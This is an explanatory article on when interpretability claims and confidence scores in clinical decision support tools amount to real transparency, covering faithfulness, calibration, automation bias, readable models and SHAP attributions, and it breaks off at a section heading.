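# Interpretability claims in clinical decision support: when displayed reasons and confidence scores are real transparency

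## What it means to call a clinical tool interpretable

Clinical decision support is software that gives a health professional patient-specific information or recommendations about diagnosis, prevention or treatment. Older systems applied rules that people had written. Many newer ones use machine learning. Developers fit a model to thousands of past records or images, and the model then makes a prediction from a new patient's data using a calculation too large for anyone to follow by hand. Because doctors are wary of advice without reasons, developers often add a list of factors, a coloured overlay or a percentage to the screen and describe the tool as interpretable, explainable or transparent. An interpretability claim is a statement by a developer or author that users can understand why the tool produced its output.

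In a hypothetical case, a screen shows a 32% risk of acute kidney injury within 48 hours for a 74-year-old woman on the first night after a bowel operation. It lists low blood pressure during surgery, rising creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function) and age as contributing factors. It also shows a confidence of 91% and a one-sentence rationale: the fall in blood pressure probably reduced blood flow to the kidneys.

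A doctor would probably take the 32% to mean that about a third of patients like this one go on to develop kidney injury. The three factors look like what raised the score, so that it would have been lower without them. The rationale looks like an account of how the software reached the score. The meaning of the 91% is less clear. If the 32% is accurate, it already expresses the uncertainty about the outcome, so the 91% has to measure something else. It might be how stable the 32% would be if the developers had used different patients, or how often the tool's "high risk" label turns out to be right. A confidence score is any number a tool displays as its certainty, so a doctor can't assume either meaning from the word "confidence" alone.

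People use "transparency" here for three kinds of information, apart from the word's statutory meanings. The first is about the tool: whose records the developers used, what inputs it takes, how well it performed and on whom. The second is about the reasoning in this case, which the factors and the rationale are supposed to supply. The third is about the uncertainty in this case. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2020) treats measuring and communicating uncertainty as a kind of transparency in its own right.

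A tool can offer one of these and lack the others. INFLUENCE, for instance, estimates the risk that breast cancer will return in patients who have completed curative treatment. *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels et al., 2026) describes how another team used it to guide the choice of primary therapy, which led to inadequate treatment recommendations. A plain statement of which patients the tool was for might have exposed that mistake, while even a perfect list of contributing factors for each patient would not have.

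### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what determined the model's output, and plausible if it sounds right to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) criticizes researchers for often failing to distinguish the two, and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when someone acts on it.

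Suppose, in the kidney screen example, that the hospital sends patients with fragile kidneys to one particular ward, and the model has learned that patients with that ward's code often develop kidney injury. The code accounts for most of this woman's 32%. A second program, trained on doctors' notes, writes the sentence about blood pressure, which a consultant would consider medically sound. But changing her recorded blood pressure to normal only lowers the score to 31%, while changing the ward code instead lowers it to 12%. The rationale is plausible but false, and this matters for other patients. A similar patient who is placed on another ward because of a bed shortage will get a reassuringly low score, and a doctor who believes the blood-pressure explanation will have no reason to distrust it.

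The rationale in this example is a post hoc explanation, meaning that a separate step produces it after the model has given its output. Jacovi and Goldberg single out this arrangement, a text generator trained on human-written explanations, as one with no guarantee of faithfulness. Most feature attribution methods, which assign each input a share of the responsibility for a prediction, are also post hoc. For an image, the result is usually a heat map, a coloured overlay marking the parts said to have influenced the prediction. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) adds that plausibility depends on the reader's knowledge and biases, so the same display may convince a junior doctor but not a specialist.

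The alternative is an inherently interpretable model, simple enough that a person can follow its actual computation. The usual case is a points score, which might assign two points for age over 70, three for low blood pressure during surgery and one for diabetes, then use a table to convert the total into a risk. Here the displayed reasons and the computation can be the same. Even so, Jacovi and Goldberg regard "inherently interpretable" as a claim that someone has to verify. Their example is attention, the weights many neural networks use to emphasise some parts of the input over others. Researchers had presented these weights as a built-in explanation, but later experiments cast doubt on whether they reflected the model's reasoning.

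Asking doctors whether an explanation seems right measures only its plausibility. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a paper on machine-written descriptions of what happens inside AI models, requires that any check on faithfulness be capable of refuting the explanation. The ward-code test meets this requirement because it could have gone the other way. If the score had fallen sharply when the blood pressure changed, the rationale would have been supported. Faithfulness will usually be a matter of degree, since an explanation short enough to read leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg think researchers should ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its use instead of looking for a perfectly faithful one.

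### Ranking patients and getting the percentages right

The 32% would raise a separate problem even if the explanation were perfect. A risk model can do well or badly at two things, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well it ranks patients who have a condition above those who do not. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about one in five patients given a 20% risk has the condition.

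A model can have excellent discrimination and still give useless percentages. Halving every prediction of a well-calibrated model doesn't change how it ranks patients by risk, so its discrimination stays the same, but its predicted risks are now about half the observed rates.

| Group of 100 patients | Original prediction | Prediction after halving | Patients with the condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
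| Low risk | 10% | 5% | 10 |
| Middle | 40% | 20% | 40 |
| High risk | 80% | 40% | 80 |

The AUROC depends only on comparisons between pairs of patients, and halving every prediction leaves the order within each pair unchanged. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.82 in both columns. But halving ruins the calibration. The original predictions add up to 130 cases, which is the number that occur, while the halved ones add up to 65. A displayed 20% now corresponds to a true frequency of 40%. Fonseca and Lopes (2017), in *Calibration of Machine Learning Classifiers for Probability of Default Modelling*, ran the same exercise on a toy dataset for credit scoring. The AUROC stayed at 0.91, while the Brier score, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, worsened from 0.17 to 0.26.

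This difference can decide a patient's treatment. ADNEX estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, often with a recommended threshold of 10% for advanced surgery. A woman with an estimate of 16% is above that threshold, but she would fall below it if the estimate were halved. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) imagine dividing ADNEX's probabilities by 100. Even a woman at extremely high risk would then be advised against advanced surgery, although the AUROC would not change.

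*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison of two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk in 2 million patients. NICE Framingham ranked patients very slightly better than QRISK2-2011, with an AUROC of 0.776 against 0.771, but it overestimated their risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while QRISK2 would select 110.

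Nobody can check calibration on one patient. Whether or not the woman on the ward develops kidney injury, her outcome would not show that the 32% estimate was wrong. Checking calibration requires a group of patients, preferably from the place where doctors will use the tool, because disease rates and measurement habits differ between hospitals. External validation means testing a model on patients from a place or period that its developers did not use to build it. The 2019 article describes a model for obstructive coronary artery disease that was built on 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres. When tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, the model overestimated risk and its predictions were too extreme.

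### Automation bias and the three questions

A display may also make a doctor's decisions worse. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of this bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers staged the suggestions, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, so these percentages do not carry over directly to a working clinic.

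Training in AI does not seem to remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to critically evaluate AI output. They could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six written cases, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The group given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while the group whose recommendations contained planted errors in three cases scored 73.3%. Because the trial had no group without AI, the difference in scores combines the effect of following wrong advice with the effect of not having correct advice.

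Three questions apply to any display of reasons or confidence scores. Does it match what the model computed? Do its numbers match what happens to patients? Do doctors make better decisions with it, especially when the model is wrong?

A good answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with a deliberately absurd system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is incorrect. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and perform better, so the answer to the third question is yes, even though every highlight is false as an account of what the model did. Similarly, Van Calster and colleagues argue that good discrimination and calibration do not establish that a model can aid decisions about surgery, because that depends on the relative harms of a missed case and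 a false alarm. An explanation may also faithfully describe a bad prediction. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) observe in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* that a persuasive explanation can provide little evidence that the prediction is dependable.

### How researchers have tested interpretability claims

Researchers have mostly asked small groups of clinicians what they think of the explanations. Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, collected 31 studies that tested explanations for clinical decision support with people. Over 80% used post hoc methods. The most common, used in 12 studies, was SHAP, a feature attribution method based on game theory. Samples ranged from 3 to 116 participants, with a median of about 16, and only nine studies had 30 or more. Twenty studies found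 a mainly positive attitude among clinicians, eleven a neutral one, and none a negative one.

That favorable reception doesn't answer any of the three questions. In one of the surveyed studies, by Kumar and colleagues, physicians ranked the features they considered important for predicting sepsis, then saw the ranking from LIME, another attribution method. The two lists shared at least two features in 69% of cases. This measures plausibility, or whether the explanation agrees with doctors, but it can easily be mistaken for evidence of something more. If the model had relied on something like a ward code, a faithful explanation would have done badly on the test and a false one could have done well.

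*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians. Thirteen measured how explanations affected performance compared with the same kind of advice without them. Five found an improvement, six no effect, and two a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to follow wrong advice. In two others, they lowered trust or understanding when the advice was wrong, as one would hope. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and twelve used simulated AI whose advice the researchers controlled.

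For medical images, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 evaluations by clinicians and found a similar split. Attribution methods, which include most heat maps, were associated with better impressions among clinicians, but their relation to actual decisions was less clear. Faithfulness has received even less attention. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* cites a meta-analysis of 62 decision support studies that found none evaluating explanation fidelity, clinician trust or usability in real-world settings.

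Clinicians may also want other information more than reasons for the individual prediction. Mingels and colleagues interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands in 2024. The clinicians wanted to know where the training patients came from, how many there were and who had been left out, so that they could judge whether their own patient belonged to that population. They found the AUROC hard to act on and asked for false positives and false negatives at the thresholds where they make decisions. Several AI experts wanted the display to include an uncertainty band to flag unusual cases. Both groups wanted specific warnings about misuse, but some experts wanted the software to block predictions outside its scope, while some clinicians thought that this judgement was theirs. Both groups also wanted a short summary inside the clinical software, with more detail on request.

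Most of these requests concern transparency about the tool. The interviewers may have encouraged that by showing participants three documentation formats that describe a model in general rather than its reasoning about a particular patient. Participants found none of the three sufficient. They liked the first page of Model Facts, a summary modelled on drug fact boxes, but also wanted the details of the training data that they found in TRIPOD-AI, a checklist for research papers. The team invited 26 people, and the eight clinicians who took part all worked in specialised centres, so the sample probably leans towards people with an interest in AI.

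Mingels and Penders (2026) later reanalysed the same sixteen interviews and concluded that clinicians look for guidance they can act on more than for technical transparency, and that their needs vary with role and setting. For example, an oncologist choosing a treatment and a radiologist reading a scan may need different things from the same screen.

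## A pneumonia model whose reasoning could be read, and what explicit decision paths show

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in which several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die. Hospitals could then admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, which pass the inputs through layers of weighted sums that nobody can follow by eye. The researchers chose logistic regression, an older method that gives each input a single weight, even though its AUROC on one dataset was 0.77, against 0.86 for the neural networks.

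They did so because of a rule about asthma. Another program in the project produced its model as a list of if-then rules, one of which assigned a lower risk of death to pneumonia patients with a history of asthma. The pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. But the project wanted a model to help decide whom to admit, and the rule would send asthmatic patients home without the care that had lowered their risk.

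The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern from the same records. In a network, though, the influence of asthma is spread over many weights and mixed with every other input, so it can't be read as a single rule. The researchers knew how to correct for asthma, for instance by retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried that they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive care, a network might recommend against admitting them too. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but as one negative weight that anyone could change.

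An ordinary accuracy test would not have caught the error, because the test patients came from the same records as the training patients. Doctors had treated asthma with the same urgency in both groups, so rating asthmatics as low risk would raise a model's score.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a readable model to data from 14,199 of the project's patients, about 11% of whom had died. The asthma pattern reappeared, and the model revealed two others that the original team had missed: chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. In a conference talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana said that the old neural network had probably learned the chest pain pattern too, but nobody knew because the rule-based program had no rule about it.

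In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) fitted a model to the pneumonia data again and found that asthma was associated with 20% lower odds of death, chronic lung disease with 18% lower odds and chest pain with more than 30% lower odds. They found similar patterns in recent intensive care records from a Boston hospital. Creatinine rises as the kidneys fail, but the predicted risk of death was highest at moderately raised levels and lower at severely raised levels, where doctors used continuous dialysis much more often.

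### Adding up one patient's risk

The readable model of 2015 is a generalized additive model. It has one curve for each input, and the height of the curve at a patient's value is what that input adds to the score. The score is in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆)

Here p is the predicted probability of death, β₀ is a baseline, and each f is the curve for one of the 46 inputs. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. The 2015 model also has ten terms for pairs of inputs, such as age with cancer, which makes 56 terms in all.

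The risk for an 86-year-old woman with a history of asthma and a diastolic blood pressure of 40 can be estimated by adding the terms for these factors to a baseline, assuming all the other terms sum to zero. Caruana and colleagues give a baseline of −2.197, which corresponds to a risk of 10%. Their curve for age adds 0.35 at 86, and a diastolic pressure between 20 and 50 adds as much as 1. For asthma, the 20% reduction in odds from the 2025 refit corresponds to a term of ln(0.8), or about −0.22. The formula 1 / (1 + e^−total) converts each running total to a probability.

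| Term | Adds | Running total | Risk of death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | | −2.20 | 10% |
| Age 86 | +0.35 | −1.85 | 14% |
| Diastolic pressure 40 | +1.00 | −0.85 | 30% |
| Asthma | −0.22 | −1.07 | 26% |

A doctor reading this table would see that asthma lowers the patient's predicted risk by four percentage points, and would probably object. The fix is to set the asthma term to zero, which raises her predicted risk to 30%, or to make it positive. A value of +0.22 would give 35%. Because each curve averages zero over the training patients, removing one does not bias the remaining predictions.

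Whoever edits the model has to supply either repaired figure from medical knowledge, since the records don't show what happens to asthmatics who go home. Deleting the asthma column and retraining may be worse than editing the curve, because retraining shifts the remaining curves, and the one for chronic lung disease could pick up part of the asthma pattern.

Reading the curves also exposed oddities in the records. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120, and no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Apparently the hospitals had coded every normal heart rate as zero.

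Additive models get harder to read as they grow. Caruana and colleagues built a second one, for readmission within 30 days, with more than 4,000 terms. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, they show the six terms that contributed most. Four are counts of earlier hospital stays and two are drugs. Together they add about 1.5 to the log-odds, but moving from the average risk of 9% to 93% takes a rise of almost 5. The list is faithful, because each figure is exactly what the model added, but it accounts for less than a third of that rise. Individual terms can be hard to read too. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the surfaces these models learn for pairs of inputs are often so irregular that practitioners can't interpret them or check them against what they know.

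### Decision paths, real and imitated

A decision tree makes a prediction through a series of questions. A small tree for pneumonia might check whether diastolic pressure is below 50, then whether the patient is over 85, then whether breathing is fast. An explicit decision path is the list of answers that led to one patient's prediction, for example "pressure not below 50, over 85, breathing fast, so high risk". *ReasonX* (2026) uses this list as the explanation for the prediction.

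A points score is a coarse additive model with no branches, in which every term is a whole number. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes a score, built by an algorithm, that predicts re-arrest after release from prison. A total of 0 means a risk of 26.9%, 1 means 50% and 2 means 73.1%, so each point adds 1 to the log-odds. Physicians have designed hundreds of such scores by hand.

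When a decision tree makes the prediction, the path on the screen shows the steps that produced it. But a screen can show the same kind of path when the prediction comes from a black box, a model that is too complicated to follow or that its owner keeps secret. To produce that path, developers run the black box on many patients and fit a small tree to its outputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes an early example, TREPAN, a 1995 method for neural networks. The usual test of such a tree is fidelity, the share of patients for whom it agrees with the black box.

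If fidelity is 90%, the path leads to a different answer from the black box's for 100 of every 1,000 patients. Those patients may be concentrated in one group. If 800 patients reach an endpoint of the tree where agreement is 99% and the other 200 reach one where it is 54%, overall fidelity is still 90%, even though the path gives a different answer for nearly half of the 200. *ReasonX* attaches a separate fidelity to each endpoint, which is more useful to a doctor than the average.

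Rudin's conclusion that nobody can trust any of the explanations if a tenth are wrong seems too strong for this failure, because the hospital's software can run both models on every patient and withhold the path when they disagree. The other 900 patients, on whom the models agree, are the harder problem, because two models can give the same answer for different reasons. In the kidney screen example, where the model relied on the ward code, an imitation tree might split on previous kidney disease instead and agree with the model on nearly everyone. Its explanation of the model would still be false, and comparing outputs on the patients where they agree would not reveal this.

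The 2026 survey reports a proof by Vidal and Schiffer that any random forest or boosted model, both of which combine many trees, can be replaced by a single tree that gives identical predictions. Even the smallest such tree may be too large to read.

Liu and Yang (2026) measured this trade-off between accuracy and length in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*. They trained models on records from the International Stroke Trial, then had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, write an additive formula for each model from its predictions alone. These formulas reproduced 97.6% of the variation in the models' log-odds, compared with 95.9% for formulas an analyst fitted. But they had a median of 128 terms, against the analyst's 42, and Liu and Yang do not suggest that a clinician could read one at a glance.

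### What a true path leaves open

A decision path shows associations, not causes, even when it is the model's own computation. A tree that learned the creatinine pattern could accurately display "creatinine very high, so lower risk". Lengerich and colleagues warn that software built on such a pattern might divert care from the sickest patients, or even treat a high creatinine level as a target.

People may also notice a pattern without being sure of its cause. Intensive care is the standard explanation for the asthma result, and Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. Yet *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* found that among critically ill patients with severe sepsis, those with stable asthma had a 35% lower hazard of dying within 28 days. Pneumonia and severe sepsis are different conditions, but if asthma is associated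 with better survival even among patients who are all critically ill, admission to intensive care may not fully explain the asthma result.

A path can also depend on an arbitrary choice between equivalent trees. Suppose a model predicts high risk only when a patient has both low blood pressure and fast breathing. One tree tests blood pressure first and another tests breathing first, but they give the same prediction for every patient. For someone with normal pressure and fast breathing, the first tree's path is "pressure normal, so low risk", while the second's is "breathing fast, pressure normal, so low risk". The second path makes breathing look relevant, although the prediction would be the same at any breathing rate. If nobody has measured the patient's breathing, the second tree can't give a prediction, even though normal pressure is enough to predict low risk.

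McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, counted how often this happens. On a dataset of 569 breast masses, they found an average of about 24,000 trees that were almost as good as the best one, judged by errors and size together. Only about 4,700 of these differed in their predictions, and the rest were rearrangements or had redundant branches. They rewrite each tree as a minimal set of conditions that are enough for each answer, which removes the arbitrary order but does not choose between the 4,700. Models that are about equally accurate overall can still disagree about individual patients, which *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) calls predictive multiplicity. One tree could give a woman a clear path to "benign" and another an equally clear path to "malignant", and she could not tell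 from the path she is shown that the other exists.

The inputs to a decision path can also be hard to inspect. Blood pressure comes from a cuff, but "irregular border" on a skin photograph may come from a neural network. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) offers step-by-step decision pathways for images, with a vision-language model helping to build the sequence of visual concepts. Each step has a readable name, but a doctor can't see how the network scored the concept. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes how the score for a named concept can carry extra information that helps the prediction but has nothing to do with the name. A clinician who corrects that score would then change the result for reasons unrelated to the concept's clinical meaning.

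### Whether readable models are less accurate

Rudin argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019 that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly would duplicate the model and make the black box unnecessary, while any other explanation would be wrong for some patients. Rudin added that a doctor with information that isn't in the database can adjust a points score sensibly, because it is clear what the score already includes.

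When the inputs are meaningful measurements in a table, simple models often do about as well as complicated ones, and Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. Reading a model also helps researchers find faults in the data and improve the next version. Rudin concedes that interpretable models can take more computation and more expert time to build, and a doctor may reasonably prefer a complicated model when it does predict better.

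The table compares AUROCs from four studies. The pneumonia and readmission figures come from Caruana and colleagues, and the stroke figures come from Liu and Yang. *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2025) compares a hospital points score with boosted trees. *Development and validation of a prognostic prediction model for elderly patients* covers sepsis with acute kidney injury, and its figures in the table come from external validation.

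| Task | Readable models | Black-box models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death from pneumonia | Additive 0.858, logistic regression 0.843 | Boosting 0.849, random forest 0.846 |
| Readmission within 30 days | Additive 0.783, logistic regression 0.752 | Boosting 0.784, random forest 0.767 |
| Death or dependency after stroke | Additive 0.794, logistic regression 0.794 | Boosted trees 0.792, neural network 0.791 |
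| Falls in hospital | Points score 0.91 | Boosted trees 0.94 |
| Outcome of sepsis with kidney injury | Logistic regression 0.767, single tree 0.745 | Random forest 0.885, boosted trees 0.805 |

Additive models lose almost no accuracy in the first three rows. The falls score loses some, misordering 9 of every 100 pairs made up of a patient who falls and one who doesn't, while the boosted trees misorder 6. The much larger gap in the last row is weak evidence. On the study's internal test patients, logistic regression scored 0.745 and the random forest 0.729. Models rarely do far better on outside patients than on internal ones, so the 0.885 may be largely due to that particular outside group.

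Other comparisons are similarly mixed. *An interpretable XGBoost model for contrast-associated acute kidney injury* reports only a limited gain over logistic regression with the same eight predictors. The review *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that opaque models outperformed readable ones across 16 biopharmaceutical tasks, but by a limited margin. The gap can be larger outside medicine. *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces a general ranking of methods for tabular data in which TabPFN-v2, a pretrained neural network, has a rating of 1,327, compared with 1,150 for the best version of one additive method and 435 for linear models.

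Rudin is therefore right that the trade-off is not inevitable, though it sometimes exists, as the reply argues. How much accuracy a hospital would give up also depends on which readable model it chooses. Single trees and short scores are the easiest to read, but they tend to lose more accuracy than additive models. Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. As a weaker alternative, Rudin proposes requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task. The weaker proposal fits this evidence better, because nobody can know the size of the accuracy gap before trying both kinds of model.

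Some researchers dispute that choosing a black box means losing much readability. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found an AUROC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for an additive model, and concluded that adding explanations to the black box kept its accuracy while losing little of what the additive model would have shown. The study judged explanations by the performance of predictors built from them, so it does not settle whether the explanations give the model's actual reasons.

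### An interpretable model for reading EEGs

Rudin considers tables of measurements the easy case for this approach. Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022) applied it to electrical recordings of the brain in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*. Rudin is a senior author of the study, which *NEJM AI* published in 2024. Intensive care units use these recordings to detect seizures and related patterns that can injure the brain. The model compares a new recording with stored examples from real patients, and its explanation is that the recording resembles those examples. To classify the recording, it multiplies each similarity by a weight for each of six patterns and adds up the results.

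On seizures and four related patterns, the model had a significantly higher AUROC than SPaRCNet, the leading black-box model for the task. Averaged over the six patterns, its AUROC was 0.91 at the hospital that supplied the training data and 0.85 at another hospital. Eight medical professionals who were not EEG experts classified 100 recordings with and without the model, two weeks apart. Their average accuracy rose from 47% to 71% with the model, and all eight improved.

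The gain is large, but we can't attribute it to the explanations. The study compared participants who had no AI with participants who saw both a similar example and a bar chart of the model's predictions, so a black box that showed only the bar chart might have helped as much. The researchers also chose recordings on which experts largely agreed, whereas two raters agreed only 52% of the time on the full dataset.

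Barnett and colleagues say their explanations have perfect fidelity, but they acknowledge that only the model's final steps are interpretable. A neural network first turns each recording into 1,275 numbers, which the model uses to measure similarity. A clinician can see that two recordings count as similar but has to guess whether the reason is the height of the waves or their spacing. The researchers also started this network from SPaRCNet's weights, so their interpretable model is partly built on the black-box model it outperformed.

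### Finding a reversed risk factor in a black box

The pneumonia researchers rejected their neural networks because they could not find out what else was wrong with them. Such flaws may be easier to find now. Liu and Yang planted one flaw in each of 24 copies of their stroke models. In some copies they reversed the effect of a risk factor, much as the effect of asthma was reversed in the pneumonia data. GPT-6 Astra audited each copy three times, again seeing only predictions, and found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on the copy with the smallest reversal. A script that Liu and Yang wrote to detect the flaws found all 24.

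The flaws were mostly large, and the instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for, so the result is weaker evidence about faults that nobody has thought of. The auditor also raised many false or trivial alarms. In 21 of 24 runs on models without a planted flaw, it listed at least one problem, and 15% of the reports that Liu and Yang could check described something they did not find in the model. A doctor would still have to decide which of the remaining patterns are errors, as the pneumonia researchers did with asthma.

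## Risk dashboards that list contributing factors

An audit like Liu and Yang's examines a whole model before anyone relies on it. A doctor looking at one patient usually sees a risk score with a list of "top contributing factors". When the score comes from an additive model, the software can take the list directly from the model's terms. Boosted trees and neural networks have no such terms, so developers use a post hoc attribution method, most often SHAP, to divide each prediction among the inputs.

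### Dividing a risk between two inputs

Suppose a model predicts whether a patient will deteriorate from two inputs, blood pressure and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. For a patient with normal values of both, it predicts a 10% risk. Low blood pressure alone raises the prediction to 20%, high lactate alone raises it to 30%, and the two together raise it to 60%. The predicted risk for a patient with both is 50 percentage points above the baseline, and the dashboard has to show how much of that increase is due to each.

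Separately, the two inputs add 10 and 20 points. The other 20 points appear only when both are abnormal, so there is no obvious reason to attribute them to either input. If we add the inputs one at a time, the extra points are counted toward whichever comes second, so we try both orders and take the average.

| Order | Low blood pressure adds | High lactate adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blood pressure first | 20 − 10 = 10 | 60 − 20 = 40 |
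| Lactate first | 60 − 30 = 30 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| Average | 20 | 30 |

These averages are called Shapley values, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who devised the rule in the 1950s to divide a game's winnings among cooperating players. A dashboard would list "high lactate, +30 points" above "low blood pressure, +20 points".

With n inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

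The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The second bracket is how much the prediction changes when input i is added to S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i, which is one half for each set in the example.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They showed that Shapley values are the only way of dividing a prediction among its inputs that has three desirable properties. The shares must add up exactly to the gap between the baseline and the patient's prediction, a missing input must get nothing, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much as before to every set of other inputs. This explains their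 appeal, but the proof is about how to divide a prediction and doesn't establish that the result answers a doctor's question.

### What SHAP approximates

The number of combinations doubles with each added input, from four for two inputs to more than a million for 20. SHAP therefore usually estimates the shares. The general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, runs the model on a sample of combinations and fits a simple weighted formula to the results. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) points out that its approximations assume that the inputs are independent and the model is linear, neither of which is likely for blood tests and boosted trees. Another version, Tree SHAP, is faster because it uses the structure of tree-based models.

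A second difficulty would remain even with more computing power. Most models can't make a prediction if an input such as blood pressure is missing. To leave an input out, SHAP fills it in with values from a comparison group of other patients and averages the predictions. So the 30% for "lactate alone" is the average prediction when this patient's lactate is combined with other patients' blood pressures.

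The shares depend on the comparison group. In the example, the comparison patients all had normal values. If the hospital instead uses intensive care patients with normal blood pressure and high lactate, the baseline becomes 30%. This patient's high lactate no longer raises her risk above the baseline, so low blood pressure gets all 30 remaining points and lactate drops off the list. The model, the patient and her predicted risk of 60% haven't changed. The first list explains why she is at higher risk than a healthy patient, and the second explains why she is at higher risk than others in intensive care. A doctor can't tell which list is on the screen unless the dashboard names the comparison group.

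Correlated inputs can also lead the software to credit an input the model doesn't use. Suppose a different model uses only blood pressure, and predicts 60% when it is low and 20% when it is normal. Half the patients in the records have low pressure, and only those patients have high lactate. The baseline is 40%, so for a patient with low pressure and high lactate, the software must divide 20 points between the two inputs. If it fills in blood pressure without regard to lactate, blood pressure gets all 20 points, which is correct for this model. But the software may instead fill in only values that occur in patients with the same lactate. High lactate then implies low pressure, so each input gets 10 points.

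Developers have used both approaches under the name SHAP, and both can mislead. The first runs the model on combinations of inputs that no real patient has, where its predictions may be arbitrary. The second can assign importance to an input the model ignores. For example, because the hospital sent patients with fragile kidneys to one ward, the kidney screen could list previous kidney disease as a factor even though the model used only the ward code.

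### Why a factor is not a cause or a target

A Shapley value describes the model, so an accurate SHAP list for the neural networks in the pneumonia project would have shown asthma lowering the risk of death. Even specialists can mistake contributing factors for causes. *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology*, a systematic review, says that one system that lists risk factors gives information on "the probable causes".

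The shares also don't show how far the prediction would fall if a doctor corrected one input. In the two-input example, low blood pressure has a share of 20 points, but a normal reading would lower the prediction by 30 points, from 60% to 30%. Normal lactate would lower it by 40 points, although lactate's share is only 30. The two falls add up to 70 points, more than the whole rise, because each one removes the extra risk from the combination.

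Even the 30-point fall in the prediction may not reflect a change in the patient's risk. A drug can raise the blood pressure reading that the model uses without treating the bleeding or infection that lowered it. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten clinicians reviewed explanations with statements such as "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%". They rated such statements 4.2 out of 5, and one commented, "I can tell the patient what to change". But the model's predictions were based only on comparisons between people whose cholesterol already differed, so its output can't support that advice, though trials of lowering cholesterol could.

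### Two methods, two lists

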